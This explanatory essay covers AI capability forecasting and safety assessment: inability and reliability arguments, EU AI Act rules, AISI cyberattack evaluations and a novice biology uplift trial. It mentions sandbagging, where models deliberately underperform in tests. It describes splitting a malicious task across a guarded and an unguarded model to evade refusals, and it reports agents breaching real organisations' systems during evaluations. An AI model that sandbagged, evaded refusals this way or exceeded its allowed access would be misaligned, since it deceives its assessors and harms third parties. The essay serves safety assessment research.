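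The gap is clearer on tasks that need judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's short horizons are compatible with METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Naam measures what an agent completes alone, while METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants. A researcher who corrects an agent every 15 minutes may still get much more done than without it. A forecast about AI research therefore has to specify whether it covers agents working alone or with researchers.

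### What LeCun and the fast view assume

LeCun's forecast that large language models won't lead to human-like intelligence assumes that the model inside an agent must predict the effects of physical actions, that its training won't teach it to do so, and that no tool can do it instead. If he is right, we should lower forecasts about robots and general intelligence, but change little in forecasts about programming or mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof.

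People who expect rapid progress usually start from METR's trend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, which agents can already do. He cites the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thought agents might do tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. The reported task length of a working week is well short of that, but at the current rate of doubling, agents would close the gap in only about five months.

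In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The fast view assumes that the model will keep getting better at the steps it can't hand to a tool, and that progress on tasks with clear answers will carry over to the rest of the work. It doesn't assume that a language-only model can do all of that work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who gives a reason to expect progress to carry over. He thinks that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models recently became very good, because both reward persistence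 in trying many known ideas.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues count against that assumption for the models of mid-2026. The agents could do the tasks on Clark's list, but that wasn't enough to answer the research question. Whether the next models will do better depends partly on whether developers can train research judgment as they have trained coding. To do that, they need a reliable way to score research judgment, and AI reviewers might provide one. The AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human experts and, in the agents' own reviews, never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether these reviewers recognize good research or reject everything.

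## Consequences for safety assessment

A safety assessor who underestimates an agent may approve the release of a dangerous system. This mistake is easy to make because developers often justify a release by pointing to harmful things that the system can't do.

### The inability argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest safety case for AI is the *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

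Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, it has five premises:

1. The assessors have identified the easiest ways in which the system could help someone cause unacceptable harm. If it can't help with these, it can't help with harder ones.
2. The test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, so a system that fails the tests would also fail in reality.
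3. The test set-ups cover the ways in which people would use the system, from chatting with it to building an agent on it.
4. The system scored below the danger threshold in every set-up.
5. The tests brought out as much of the system's ability as the attacker in question could.

A low score from a model without tools supports premise 4 for one set-up. It doesn't support premise 3, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that can do more than the attacker could with a chat window. Premise 5 concerns *elicitation*, the effort to get a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard for elicitation includes a harness, further training on suitable data, and tools such as a web browser. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, also lists access to outside tools among the ways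 to improve a model after training.

All four models that Song and colleagues tested failed the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi in text alone but solved it once they could run Python. If solving the puzzle were dangerous, assessors relying on a text-only test would have wrongly judged all four models safe.

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting danger thresholds low, so that a system below them would not become dangerous with some later improvement. The margin may have to be very large, since Moghe and Chin's best harness more than quadrupled a model's direct-answer score without changing its weights.

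Less thorough elicitation can be enough when the attacker has little skill. A text-only test could therefore support a narrow claim about unskilled users of a chatbot without tools, though few current products fit that description. Premise 5 can also fail because a model deliberately does badly in a test (*sandbagging*), and giving the model tools doesn't solve that problem.

A limit that applies to every computer gives an inability argument much better support. Trying every key of a 128-bit cipher would take more than ten trillion years at a billion billion keys a second, and a code interpreter doesn't change that. But this rules out only brute-force search, and an attacker may still be able to steal the key.

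### The reliability argument

People also cite the limits of language models as a reason not to deploy agents, as Vishal Sikka did when he warned that they can't be reliable. To decide whether a system is reliable enough for a job, assessors need to know how often it fails in ordinary use, whereas showing that it is too weak to do harm requires knowing what it can do at its best.

A system can fail both assessments. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts at some kind of task. No company should rely on it for work of that kind. But if the task is harmful and an attacker can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

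1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The agent is then too unreliable to deploy and too capable to release without safeguards. (Real attempts are rarely independent, and a failed one may alert the victim.)

A text-only test can underestimate or overestimate an agent's reliability. It will underestimate an agent that does its arithmetic in Python, but it will miss the errors that tools introduce, such as the wrong answers that models copied from a broken calculator. Arguments that a product is reliable and that it is harmless must cover the same system, so a developer who counts on search and code execution for reliability must include them when arguing that the product is harmless.

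### Whether safety belongs to models or systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argued that the whole field mistakenly treats safety as a property of models. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, a shop and a fraudster may both ask a model for a polite email that tells customers to update their payment details. The text could be identical, but whether it does harm depends on who sends it and where the link leads, information the model may not have.

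Testing models one at a time can also miss misuse that combines them, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. An attacker can split a task, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable, well-guarded model and the easy but clearly malicious parts to a weaker model without such guards. In several kinds of misuse, these combinations succeeded much more often than either model alone.

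The strong model seems safe because it refuses harmful requests, and the weak one because it can't fulfil them. Neither protection works against the combination, because the attacker asks the strong model only for things it won't refuse and the weak one only for things it can do. Inferring that the pair is safe because each model is safe would again be the fallacy of composition. The weak model's inability doesn't show that it is safe here, because another company's model can serve as its tool. No developer can test for this completely, because that would require knowing which models other companies will release.

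*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding where each belongs takes care. The comparison with computers is also imperfect, because an ordinary computer does nothing harmful until somebody supplies a harmful program, whereas a capable model may be able to write one.

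Both sides are partly right. Let S be the set of all systems that likely misusers could build around a model. What matters for release is the worst case,

R = the highest probability, over all systems in S, that the system can do the harmful task

R depends on the model, so assessors have to test the model. But they can estimate R only by building systems around the model and testing those systems. Each test gives only a lower limit on R, while an inability argument requires an upper limit.

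How a developer releases a model determines how large S is. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withhold tools, filter requests and close accounts. If the developer publishes the weights, S includes every system that anyone can build with them, with or without safeguards, and adding systems to S can never lower R. The developer also can't take the model back, because people will have copied it. For this reason, Goemans and colleagues think that a safety case for openly released weights may need more foresight about later misuse. An assessment of such a model that covered only the developer's own product would miss most of the relevant systems.

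### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. An *AI system* is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A *general-purpose AI system* contains a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

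Under the Act's recitals, a model becomes a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot is therefore a system even if it has no tools, but most of the theorems describe a bare transformer, which is not a system.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The strictest duties for models apply only to those with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when regulators designate it as having systemic risk.

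The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules criticised this threshold in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected it to cover hundreds of models within a few years and wanted the Commission to explore thresholds that account for capabilities.

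A threshold based on training compute can also miss models that become much more capable with tools. Davidson and colleagues found that tools sometimes improve a score as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. On such a test, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ and still fall below the threshold. Regulators could still designate the model, but they would first have to identify it by other means.

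#### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the rules for models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories in September 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list.

That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), formally covers models and not systems. But signatories agree that, as far as they can reasonably foresee, a risk assessment should include the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Their main tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match two things:

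- the elicitation that the relevant misusers could manage
- the way people are expected to use the model, including an equivalent harness or access to tools

A text-only test therefore can't meet this standard by itself if the developer plans to sell the model as an agent. Under the Code, developers should also give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It lists both access to tools and "lack of performance reliability" as possible sources of risk, so it also covers the reliability argument.

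The second requirement covers uses that the developer has planned or considered, and known uses of similar models. It doesn't cover a harness that nobody has thought of yet. Developers must keep monitoring a model after release, which may reveal such a harness, but by then people may already be using it.

The requirement also gives little guidance on how much elicitation is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' models against the requirement. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores based on five attempts in some tests on weapons. An attacker might make far more than five attempts.

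The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, were due to start on the same day, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In late 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its rules for the models inside agents, but its most detailed safety requirements for the agents themselves don't apply yet.

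#### A developer's own framework

OpenAI also separates the model's capabilities from the system's safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, on 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to cross the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

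OpenAI can't use an inability argument for these capabilities, so it needs another argument for release. Goemans and colleagues describe two. A *control* argument is that the safeguards prevent the harm, and a *trustworthiness* argument is that the model consistently behaves well even though it could do harm. Restricting access is a form of control, so assessors have to test the safeguards along with the model, because the model would fail without them.

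### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far models can get in a 32-step cyberattack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

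AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, up from three. Both versions had the same name, so a specification has to identify the exact version of the weights. With only ten attempts each, the improvement could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their results would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of a real improvement. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier one had failed.

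That earlier failure would have been poor support for an inability argument. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. AISI warned at the time that the result didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Premise 2 of the template failed because the test wasn't a good measure of that ability.

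A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%, an evaluator would need 29 independent failures and no successes.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. In a separate set of shorter tests, AISI allows only 2.5 million. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this lower limit and a simple harness understate what models can do, but AISI keeps both so that results remain comparable over time. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A token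 limit that is suitable for measuring progress can therefore be too low to show that a model is unable to do a task.

The tests were also easier than a real attack because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. An inability argument therefore fails for small, weakly defended networks, and the tests neither support nor refute one for well-defended networks.

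AISI deliberately gave Mythos Preview access to the simulated networks, but evaluators don't always know what an agent can reach. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR described in a report the following month. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Network access is part of the system under test, so evaluators have to check what an agent can reach instead of relying on what they meant to allow.

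### A trial with novices in a laboratory

When a person carries out the final steps, that person is also part of the system. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that resembles the steps for making a virus. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

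Only 4 of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference doesn't show that the models made people worse, or that they had no effect. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with the models and 19% without them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the result is compatible with a success rate with the models anywhere from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

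Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis planned after the trial combined the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

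The same kinds of models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this didn't help beginners more:

- A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect information in the task that depended most on technical details.
- Some of the work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.
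- Many participants may not have used the models well. Although the models could analyse photographs, 40% of the group never uploaded one.

Heavier users didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. As with tools, success depends on the probability of each step in a chain. The person has to ask the right question, the model has to answer correctly, and the person has to recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. A score on written questions mainly measures whether the model answers correctly.

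The trial gives some support to an inability argument about beginners who used ordinary chatbots in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could ask better questions and catch more mistakes. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models connected to additional tools, such as laboratory automation. Such tools could perform some of the manual steps that the beginners failed.
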